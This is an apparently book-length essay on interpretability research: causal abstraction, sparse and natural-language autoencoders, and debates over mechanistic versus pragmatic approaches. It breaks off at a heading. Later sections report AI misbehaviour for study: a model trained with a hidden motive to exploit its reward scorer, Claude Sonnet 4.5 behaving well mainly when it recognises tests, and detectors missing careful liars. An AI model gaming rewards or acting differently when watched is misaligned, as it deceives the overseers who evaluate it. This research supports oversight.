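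### Variables spread over several activations

In a trained network, a single activation often contributes to several variables. Suppose a network adds three numbers, where *S* is the sum of the first two and *c* is the third. One activation equals 2*S* + *c*, another equals *S* + 2*c*, and the network adds them and divides by three to get the total. For (1, 2, 3) both activations are 9, and for (4, 5, 6) they are 24 and 21. Changing only *S* in the (1, 2, 3) run to its value for (4, 5, 6) would give an output of 12. Copying over just the first activation gives 11 and just the second gives 10, so neither holds *S* by itself.

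But we can calculate *S* and *c* from the two activations together. If we then swap only *S* and convert back, the activations become 21 and 15, and the output is 12. A reversible conversion like this is called an alignment map. Researchers usually train the map to make as many swaps as possible succeed. They normally allow only linear maps, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the results, and often only rotations, which are linear maps that preserve distances.

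### What a score below 100 per cent means

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an algorithm that scores 70 per cent is mostly right or completely misleading. It might fit some inputs perfectly and others not at all. If a swap succeeds only when the algorithm fits both inputs, a score of 70 per cent means that the algorithm fits about 84 per cent of inputs. Some swaps also succeed even if the network ignores the swapped activations, because they leave *S* unchanged. If *a* and *b* are random numbers from 1 to 10, this happens in about 7 per cent of swaps. When the only possible answers are yes and no, far more swaps can succeed by chance.

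Another way to allow for error is to limit its size. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines an algorithm as an *η*-faithful interpretation if it abstracts the relevant parts of a network and its output differs from theirs by at most *η* on every input in the task. If *η* is 1 and the algorithm gives 12, the network can give 11 or 13, but a single answer of 14 rules the algorithm out. Under interchange intervention accuracy, 13 and 30 would be equally wrong, but a few errors of any size are allowed.

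A perfect score can also be uninformative. Sun and Toneva note that a network's own detailed calculation is always a perfect interpretation of itself. At the other extreme, "output *a* + *b* + *c*" fits any network that adds correctly but doesn't explain how it adds. A score is informative only if the algorithm has intermediate steps that could have been wrong.

### Addition and logic in GPT-2

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, *a*, *b* and *c*, without mistakes. They then looked for each possible intermediate sum in each of the model's 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could swap each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. Between those layers, no informative algorithm fitted perfectly. The sum *a* + *b* fitted better than the sums of the other pairs, probably because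 GPT-2 reads from left to right and has already seen *a*, but not *c*, when it processes *b*. The model seems to move gradually from separate numbers to a total, and at a given layer it may be further along with some inputs than with others.

They also trained the model to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not *X* and *Y*)", with 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, each proposed algorithm was at least 80 per cent accurate across all the inputs. But when they required perfect accuracy, no single algorithm covered much more than half of the inputs. Using one algorithm for some inputs and another for the rest raised coverage to 75 per cent for one pair of algorithms and 88 per cent for another.

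This trade-off resembles the one between precision and certainty, because an algorithm applied to more inputs is more likely to be wrong about some of them. Combining algorithms improves the trade-off but makes the explanation harder to understand. The method assigns inputs to algorithms by checking which swaps succeeded, so the result is partly a list, and a reader may not be able to use it to predict which algorithm would apply to a new input.

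### The non-linear representation dilemma

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
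- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

They consider these conditions reasonable in practice, although the second and third can fail.

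A perfect map exists because the map can act as an enormous codebook. Each input has its own activations, so the codebook can have an entry for (1, 2, 3) that gives *S* as 3 and *c* as 3, whether or not the network adds *a* and *b*. After a swap changes *S* to 9, the codebook converts the new values into activations that make the network output 12. The swaps all succeed, but only because the codebook contains the algorithm. Another codebook could make the swaps succeed for an algorithm that adds *b* and *c* first.

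Sutter and colleagues then trained complicated maps to see whether this happens in practice. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to determine whether either both pairs matched or neither did. With linear maps, the accuracy for an algorithm that compares each pair first was much lower in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept the results of the comparisons. With non-linear maps, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where those results were kept. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network a variable is represented.

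Non-linear maps scored well even on untrained networks. In the matching task, one reached an accuracy of more than 80 per cent on a network whose weights were still random. In another task, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of models built for research. Only the larger models learned the task, but a non-linear map made the algorithm fit untrained models of every size almost perfectly. A model with random weights can't complete these sentences, so the map must have supplied the algorithm.

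The experiments go further than the theorem, which doesn't cover untrained networks because they don't perform the task. But the results didn't match the theorem for an algorithm that begins by copying the first of the four items. Even the non-linear map scored only about 50 per cent there, and Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small.

Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore miss variables that a network stores in some other way. But if they allow any map, they learn almost nothing from finding one that works. Researchers have not agreed on a limit between these extremes.

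### Restricting the maps

Some evidence favours linear maps. As the largest Pythia model in the experiments learned to complete the sentences, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. The most complicated map, by contrast, was accurate from the start. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

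Small networks can store sequences in ways that no linear map captures. However, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, know of no pretrained large language model shown to store a causal variable non-linearly. This makes linear maps a sensible starting point, though researchers who mainly use them are likely to find mainly linear variables.

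Linear maps can mislead too. Suppose one activation holds the total *a* + *b* + *c* and determines the output, while another holds a copy of *c* that the network never uses again. A linear map can define *S* as the first activation minus the second. For (1, 2, 3), the activations are 6 and 3, so *S* is 3. If we change *S* to 9, keep *c* at 3 and convert back to activations, the first becomes 12, and so does the output. Every swap succeeds, although the rest of the network uses only the total.

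Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found a similar problem in real language models. A parasite feature links a pattern that only distinguishes inputs to an unrelated pattern that changes the output. The researchers looked for the carried ten in two-digit addition in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should give 81. Using rotations to make such swaps did not work reliably, but using a slightly more flexible linear map did. Yet when the researchers removed the two dimensions the map had picked out, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. So the model doesn't seem to depend on them, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. It may still represent the carry somewhere else.

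### Predicting new cases

A stricter test is whether a map still works on inputs unlike those used to train it, because new examples of a familiar kind are too easy. In the 2025 experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the non-linear maps worked on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when the sentences contained names absent from the training data. We would expect the same of a codebook with no entries for those names.

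Geiger and colleagues also emphasise generalisation. If a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces with a general algorithm, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, provided they can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and could then better predict whether the models would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as saying whether a price lay between two numbers when the currency was changed. An explanation is better supported if it helps to predict when the model will fail than if it only scores highly on familiar inputs.

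Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Their measure scores the similarity of two networks' activations from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.43 between networks that use different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between networks that sort and networks that count. The measure can therefore detect broad similarities between algorithms. But it relies on linear comparisons, so the question of which maps to allow remains open.

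### What it takes to carry out an algorithm

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before these experiments. Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, argued that if an object runs a program whenever its physical states can be matched to the program's states in almost any way, then even a rock could count as running one. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the parts of the object must also affect one another as the parts of the program do.

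Geiger and colleagues develop this reply by proposing that a system carries out an algorithm if, after a permitted change of variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system. They start from the view that explaining behaviour by a computation is a kind of causal explanation. In Woodward's sense, we can use such an explanation to work out what would happen if something were different. Causal abstraction makes this possible because every change to the algorithm's variables corresponds to a change in the system with the same effect.

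The 2025 theorem applies to this definition if every map is permitted. A network that adds *b* and *c* first would then also count as adding *a* and *b* first, which many people would find absurd. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept this as a minimal sense of carrying out an algorithm, but they deny that every such claim is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after more training, and a map made for a fixed list of inputs is little help with that. Someone who wants a stricter definition can still reject this answer, but both sides have reason to prefer algorithms that predict new cases.

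A less exact algorithm may be the better explanation. Suppose a network adds correctly except that it answers 13 for (9, 2, 1). An algorithm with a special rule for that input would fit perfectly. The ordinary rule for addition fails to predict that one answer, but it is simpler and lets us say the network made a mistake.

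## How much is lost when a network is summarised in circuits or in words

Researchers can test whether a network follows an algorithm only if they have a candidate algorithm. Nobody has one for most of what a language model does, so researchers look for simpler descriptions of the numbers inside the network. These descriptions range from lists of features, which readers need training to understand, to paragraphs of ordinary English, and each kind loses different information.

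### Features and replacement models

A single activation is hard to interpret because it may respond to many unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has activations by spreading each concept over several activations.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained to undo this. It rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, then rebuilds the activations from that sum. Suppose three activations are 4.1, 2.0 and 0.3, and the feature for place names has the pattern 2, 1, 0. The description "place name, strength 2" rebuilds them as 4, 2 and 0, leaving 0.1 and 0.3 as unexplained error.

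In a replacement model, researchers substitute features of this kind for parts of the network's arithmetic and trace how the features affect one another on the way to an output. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes limits of earlier methods. One kind of circuit built from autoencoder features needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. A replacement method from 2025 works on commercial models, but it doesn't fully explain attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on. Its general connections between features are also noisy, so researchers need a separate diagram for each prompt.

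In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that an autoencoder may rebuild a network's activations with little error but by a different calculation from the network's own. The replacement model and the original may therefore each contain circuits that the other lacks. If researchers find no circuit for deception in the replacement, they can't conclude that the original has none. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a search covers 30 per cent of a network's computations and misses a circuit in the other 70 per cent. For real networks, it is hard to tell what percentage a search has covered.

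Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder also assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that they combine by addition, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Like a linear map, the autoencoder may miss anything the network stores in another way.

### Networks with most of their weights removed

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train networks that would be easier to describe. They trained small transformers, the design behind most language models, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and then gradually fewer, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each unit then connected to only a few others, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over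 many units.

The researchers compared these sparse networks with ordinary "dense" ones on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it alone. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation, so that it carried no information about the particular input. The circuit usually had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

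The circuits in a sparse network were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense network with the same pretraining loss. When Gao and colleagues did the reverse test and removed only the circuit, performance on the task became much worse, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. However, the researchers acknowledge that freezing parts at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

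The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 parts and 9 connections. One part detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention component then uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the place where the quotation has to close.

Another circuit let the researchers predict new failures. Python programmers write lists in square brackets, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The circuit estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The circuit should therefore mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar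 ability.

This is good evidence for the explanation, but the description is incomplete. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues also omitted 59 smaller parts with another 1,217 connections. They took about a day to interpret each circuit by hand, and they chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple.

### The price of smaller circuits

Making a network sparser without changing its total size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions of text worse. On a plot of loss against circuit size, the best results form a frontier where we can reduce one only by increasing the other. This frontier resembles a rate-distortion curve but isn't a mathematical limit.

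When Gao and colleagues increased a network's total number of weights but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the loss fell and the circuits became smaller. One reason is that a larger network has more places to put its nonzero weights. Specifying one place among a million takes about 20 bits, and specifying one among a billion takes about 30, so the same number of nonzero weights can express more.

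The trade-off between capability and interpretability is therefore partly a matter of compute, because sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it to train and run as dense networks of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the leading models, and have found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues have also tried using a sparse network to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse network together with "bridges", which convert the activations of each network into those of the other. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across to the dense network, it became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and both tasks are very simple.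 The researchers accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a group of weights does in one task, but the same weights may do other things in other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether someone can describe the role of a single nonzero weight across all the text a model normally processes.

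Researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules describing where the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight only where the rule did not apply, and then only where it did.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only at positions where the rule applies reduces this rise to 0.0002, the rule recovers 80 per cent of the weight's effect. If restoring it only at the other positions reduces the rise to 0.0009, those positions recover 10 per cent. The rule passes, because the researchers required at least 75 per cent from the first test and at most 25 per cent from the second. They also rejected any rule that applied to more than half of all positions, since a rule that always applied would recover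 the whole effect without explaining it.

The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. For the last column, a weight had to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Network | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
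| Dense, trained on general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Most of the apparent success in the dense networks disappeared under the strictest test. The sparse networks did much better, but no reliable short description was found for at least 85 per cent of their nonzero weights. The true share without one could be lower, because the rules could refer only to nearby words, not to broader features such as whether a passage is about a person. The percentages also varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the networks' ranking stayed the same.

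Even a successful rule gives only part of an explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that it describes when a weight matters, not what the weight computes.

### Turning activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a still more readable kind of summary. The method, developed at Anthropic, turns the activations at one token into a few short paragraphs. It uses two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, writes a description of the activations. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the activations from that description alone. Reinforcement learning then favours descriptions that lead to accurate estimates.

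Both copies are first trained on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. Without this initial training, the verbaliser produces nonsense.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean).

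An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm-up and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. It is calculated from squared errors, so the typical error fell from roughly 80 per cent of the error from guessing the mean to between 45 and 63 per cent. The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each gain of the same size takes more training than the last.

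The descriptions inevitably lose some information. Each contains fewer than 500 tokens, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most 15.6 bits, so a description can carry at most 7,800 bits. A list of 4,000 activations stored at 16 bits each takes up 64,000 bits. Readable English carries much less than the maximum, because most sequences of tokens are not sentences.

### False details and true themes

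Readers can check some of a description against the passage the model was processing. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Descriptions typically get the general theme right more often than the details. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64 per cent of claims about themes were true, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about finer details.

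The share of false claims stayed roughly level during training. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding by another method.

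Claims about what happens inside a model are harder to check, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether changing a description would change the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The description of the model's activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and rebuilt the activations from both versions. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activations.

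When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Replacing the activations outright with those rebuilt from the edited description did not change the rhyme. The description therefore captured something that affects the output, but not enough to replace the original activations.

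A second test gives stronger evidence. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model usually gave an even number although the user asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and made the corresponding change to the activations, the model gave odd numbers more often, so the edit did more than promote a word that appeared in it. This evidence is limited, though, because the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up.

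### What the descriptions are good for

An imperfect description can still help researchers decide where to look. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model used it, sometimes before the question contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and later found such examples.

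They also ran a harder test with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited known flaws in the system that scored its answers, which led to odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to find the motive behind these habits. According to Anthropic, agents with the descriptions succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data, while agents without the descriptions succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time.

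This is a clear improvement, although the agents still failed in most attempts. The descriptions helped them find the motive that connected the odd habits, but not significantly more of the habits themselves. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions of a later one mentioned particular habits but not the flaws in the scoring system.

Descriptions of this kind can also suggest that a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of this on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic tended to reduce the signs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use these figures only to compare situations, because a rate of 20 per cent does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20 per cent of the time.

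The verbaliser generates hundreds of tokens for each token it describes, which limits all these uses. Applying it to every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Why recovered variance is not truth

The reconstructor needs descriptions that distinguish one set of activations from another, but the descriptions don't have to be true. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "Norway" for every passage about Sweden and "Sweden" for every passage about Norway. The reconstructor could learn to swap the names back and rebuild the activations perfectly, but the descriptions would mislead every human reader.

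Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the information is not stored in odd spellings or word order. But the test would not detect the swap between Norway and Sweden, because a faithful translation keeps the false claim.

Independent researchers have shown that something similar can happen in practice. They trained verbalisers and reconstructors for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, and tampered with the warm-up summaries. In one experiment, they ended every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage. The verbaliser dropped this sentence within the first 100 of about 780 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

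In another experiment, almost everything in the summaries was false. The final FVE was still 0.68, close to the 0.70 reached with ordinary summaries, but only 0.7 per cent of the claims in the resulting descriptions were true, compared with 7.6 per cent. Even with ordinary summaries, full training raised the FVE from 0.61 to 0.70 while the share of true claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent.

This may be partly because most of the FVE comes from the last paragraph of each description, which usually quotes the final token correctly even when the rest is false. When the researchers kept only the last paragraph of the summaries, the FVE still reached 0.67. Their model was small and they used little training data, so these results may exaggerate the problem for larger models. The descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 contained far more true claims, although their FVE was only about 0.61.

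Variance is also a poor measure of importance. Suppose two independent activations have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A description that recovers only the first explains 100/101, or about 99 per cent, of their total variance. It would omit the second even if that activation determined whether the model refuses a dangerous request.

### Whether a short, faithful explanation must exist

Better methods may reduce these losses, but only if a good explanation exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the belief that one exists "explanatory optimism". In its strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system of a suitable kind, and in its weak version they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak version is true, but they offer no arguments that it is.

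Their view of neural networks gives some grounds for hope. A network that handles new inputs well must have learned regularities in its training data, and regularities can be described more briefly than by listing every case. But, as they note, compressing a computer file doesn't make it easier to understand. Some information also has little regularity. If a model stored the birthdays of a million people, spread evenly over the year, any complete description would need about 8.5 million bits for the dates alone. "It looks up the birthday" might accurately describe the method, but no one could use it to predict the answers.

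Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow people unlimited time, memory aids and other tools, so an explanation could satisfy the strong version of their principle without being short. They compare the principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other. But imitating a network, like running it, doesn't require understanding it, which weakens the comparison. They leave others to define which systems the principle covers.

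The main reason to doubt that a network can be fully described in words is that it may rely on "alien concepts", which nobody can translate into human terms. People might learn some unfamiliar concepts with effort, as students learn those of quantum mechanics. Nobody knows how many of a large model's concepts people couldn't learn even with effort.

The weak version also needs a definition of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest variance explained, but a description could meet that standard while omitting the one activation that matters. They also endorse the view that researchers can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and must choose how to measure that precision. Someone who wants to guarantee that a model is safe needs a more exact explanation than someone who wants to adjust its style.

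Barez and colleagues are more cautious. They call translating a network into a human-readable causal model "inherently lossy" and say it is still unclear how much information is missing or how much it matters. Losing information isn't always a problem, as the odd/even description of the four-state cycle shows, but we can check every state of that cycle. With a large network, researchers can check only a small sample of inputs, and the missing information may matter for the others.

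Researchers also disagree about whether to expect a single correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has one ideal explanation in terms of its own internal structure, and they call other explanations faithful to the extent that these match it step by step. Barez and colleagues reply, in effect, that several explanations may fit all the available evidence. Their example is a series of studies of networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining things such as rotations or rearrangements. Researchers proposed an explanation in 2023, others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one, and in 2025 a third team concluded that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that covers them. The disagreement may therefore have been a sign of progress. But these networks performed a precisely defined mathematical task, and nobody has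 an equally precise definition of most of what a language model does.

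## Predicting AI behaviour from goals, character and stated reasoning

Most people who use a language model know nothing about its features or circuits. They predict its behaviour much as they would predict a colleague's, from what it seems to know, what it is trying to do and how honest or careful it usually is. These predictions can be good if the model's behaviour follows a pattern that a few words can describe.

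### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a system. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, so we don't need to open an alarm clock to predict when it will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it wants and what it ought to believe in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly.

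Dennett's example was a chess computer. Nobody could trace all its electrical currents during a game, and few opponents have read its program, but anyone who knows chess can assume that it wants to win and expect it to take an undefended queen. This method works for any good chess program on any hardware. It is less useful when several moves are about equally good, and it fails if the program has a fault. Dennett accepted that we must return to the design or physical stance to explain a breakdown.

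Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict everything on Earth by calculating the path of every particle. Suppose a man telephones his wife to say that he is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to buy some wine. Anyone who overhears the call can predict that a car will soon pull up and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martians would get the same answer from an enormous calculation, and would be amazed that a human could make the prediction so easily. He thought they would miss a real pattern, because the prediction would have come true whichever road the man took and whichever shop he stopped at.

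Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by attributing them to it. Many philosophers think this standard is too lenient, but people who only want to predict a language model don't have to settle the question.

Psychologists have a test for whether children understand that someone else can be wrong. In one version, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what the person thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review attempts to test language models this way. In one study, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) solved about as many of these tests as six-year-old children do. But the psychologist Tomer Ullman found that small changes to the tests could make the slightly older GPT-3.5 fail. When the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn,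 the model could still answer as if the person expected chocolate.

Other researchers then found that many of these mistakes disappeared if the story stated explicitly that people can see through a transparent bag. Perhaps the models could represent beliefs but had failed to connect transparency with seeing. This diagnosis is sensible and also comes from the intentional stance, but it was made after the mistakes. Like the reinterpretations of people that Davidson described, it preserves the intentional description without having predicted anything. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones may handle the bag correctly and fail on other problems.

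### Marr's levels in a language model

The British neuroscientist David Marr was more concerned with explanation than prediction. In 1982 he argued that we fully understand a system that processes information only if we can describe it at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementational level is the physical machinery. A cash register, for example, adds prices. It may store them as decimal digits and add from right to left, and it may do this with cogs or a chip.

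In ordinary software, these levels are separate because people build them separately. Someone specifies what a program should do, a programmer writes the steps, and a manufacturer makes the chip. A language model's developers specify a score, and training turns it directly into weights without anyone writing the steps.

A language model's developers know its chips, its arithmetic and its training objective, but nobody can predict from these which abilities it will have. Keller and Eisenmann point out that this knowledge makes the model look easy to understand on all three levels.

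The familiar facts about a model don't quite fit Marr's levels, which is part of the trouble. The training objective describes what training rewarded, which may differ from what the finished model does. We could say the model predicts text, follows instructions or does the job the user wants done. These descriptions usually agree, but if an instruction contains an obvious slip, a model that follows instructions will repeat it, and one that does the job will correct it. The model's arithmetic follows the same steps whether its weights make it honest or deceitful, so those steps aren't the algorithm we are looking for. The weights could go on either of the two lower levels, because they are software compared with the chip but more like neurons compared with a procedure for adding two numbers. Even the chip can affect the behaviour we want to explain, since a rounding difference can change the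 next word.

Marr's scheme is therefore more useful for sorting explanations than for deciding which ones to look for.

### Where researchers should look

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that researchers should start with higher-level explanations. It was partly a response to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The commentary points out that meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere and that few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

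The commentary also notes that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a paragraph that someone can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. It argues that if so short an explanation were possible, perhaps nobody would have needed such a large model. Results so far are also discouraging. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of one 70-billion-weight model that seemed to perform a particular task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In another test, sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. The commentary favours representation engineering, in which researchers identify a pattern of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken it.

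Forecasters can ignore molecules because the current pressure, temperature, moisture and wind nearly determine what those quantities will be over the next few days, and physicists know the equations. Psychologists have no such equations, so the mind is a very different precedent from the weather. Meteorology shows that a complex system can have a good higher-level description, but not that a language model has one. A model's size rules out explaining the whole model in a paragraph, but not explaining one behaviour.

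The commentary's best point is that compressed descriptions leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. But this is also a problem for its own proposal, because the description "honest" is much shorter than any list of circuits and leaves out far more.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, changed direction for more practical reasons. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025, explains that it no longer aims at complete reverse-engineering. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing the error with which sparse autoencoders rebuild activations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year, because a lower error didn't show whether the technique was useful. When the team tried the autoencoders on definite tasks, they were good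 at finding things nobody had been looking for, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

The team now tests its work on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in current models that resemble problems the team expects in future ones. For example, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden goal, and another group has to find that goal.

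Nanda's favourite illustration is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Its rate of misconduct in Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers at Anthropic compared the model's activations for a prompt about being in a test with those for a prompt about talking to a real user. If the first were 5, 2 and 1 and the second 1, 2 and 1, the difference of 4, 0 and 0 would represent "this is a test". The researchers subtracted such a difference from the model's activations while it took the tests again, and the rate of misconduct rose to about 8 per cent.

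This did not require understanding the whole network, and a pair of prompts worked better than autoencoders, despite years of research on them. But the team acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether such a change disturbs the model in ways other than removing its awareness of the test, so some of the 8 per cent may be a side effect.

Leo Gao, first author on the study of sparse networks, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared practical fixes to switching settings in faulty software until it runs again, which leaves the person with no idea what will break it next. Future models will probably be very different from present ones, so a fix that nobody understands may fail when people depend on it. Someone who knows why the fix works has a better chance of predicting the failure. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability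 fits?* goes further and suggests that ambitious research might produce guarantees, for instance that a model is honestly reporting its beliefs.

Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. A commenter on his post thought it was clearly impossible. To be certain of an answer about a network, we would have to rule out every hidden structure that could make the answer wrong, which involves more detail than a person can take in. Networks also compensate when researchers remove a part, so experiments can mislead. The commenter asked why defenders of the ambitious approach don't call their work pragmatic if they will settle for answers that are merely more reliable.

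The commenter seems right about guarantees, but Gao's argument about future models doesn't depend on them. Proxy tasks have the weakness he describes. Nanda's team itself warns that a lie detector that responds only to a thought like "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark but miss a careful liar. Researchers on both sides also face something like the rigid demands on economists, because a developer has to decide whether to release a particular model, however hard it is to explain.

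### Character as a cause

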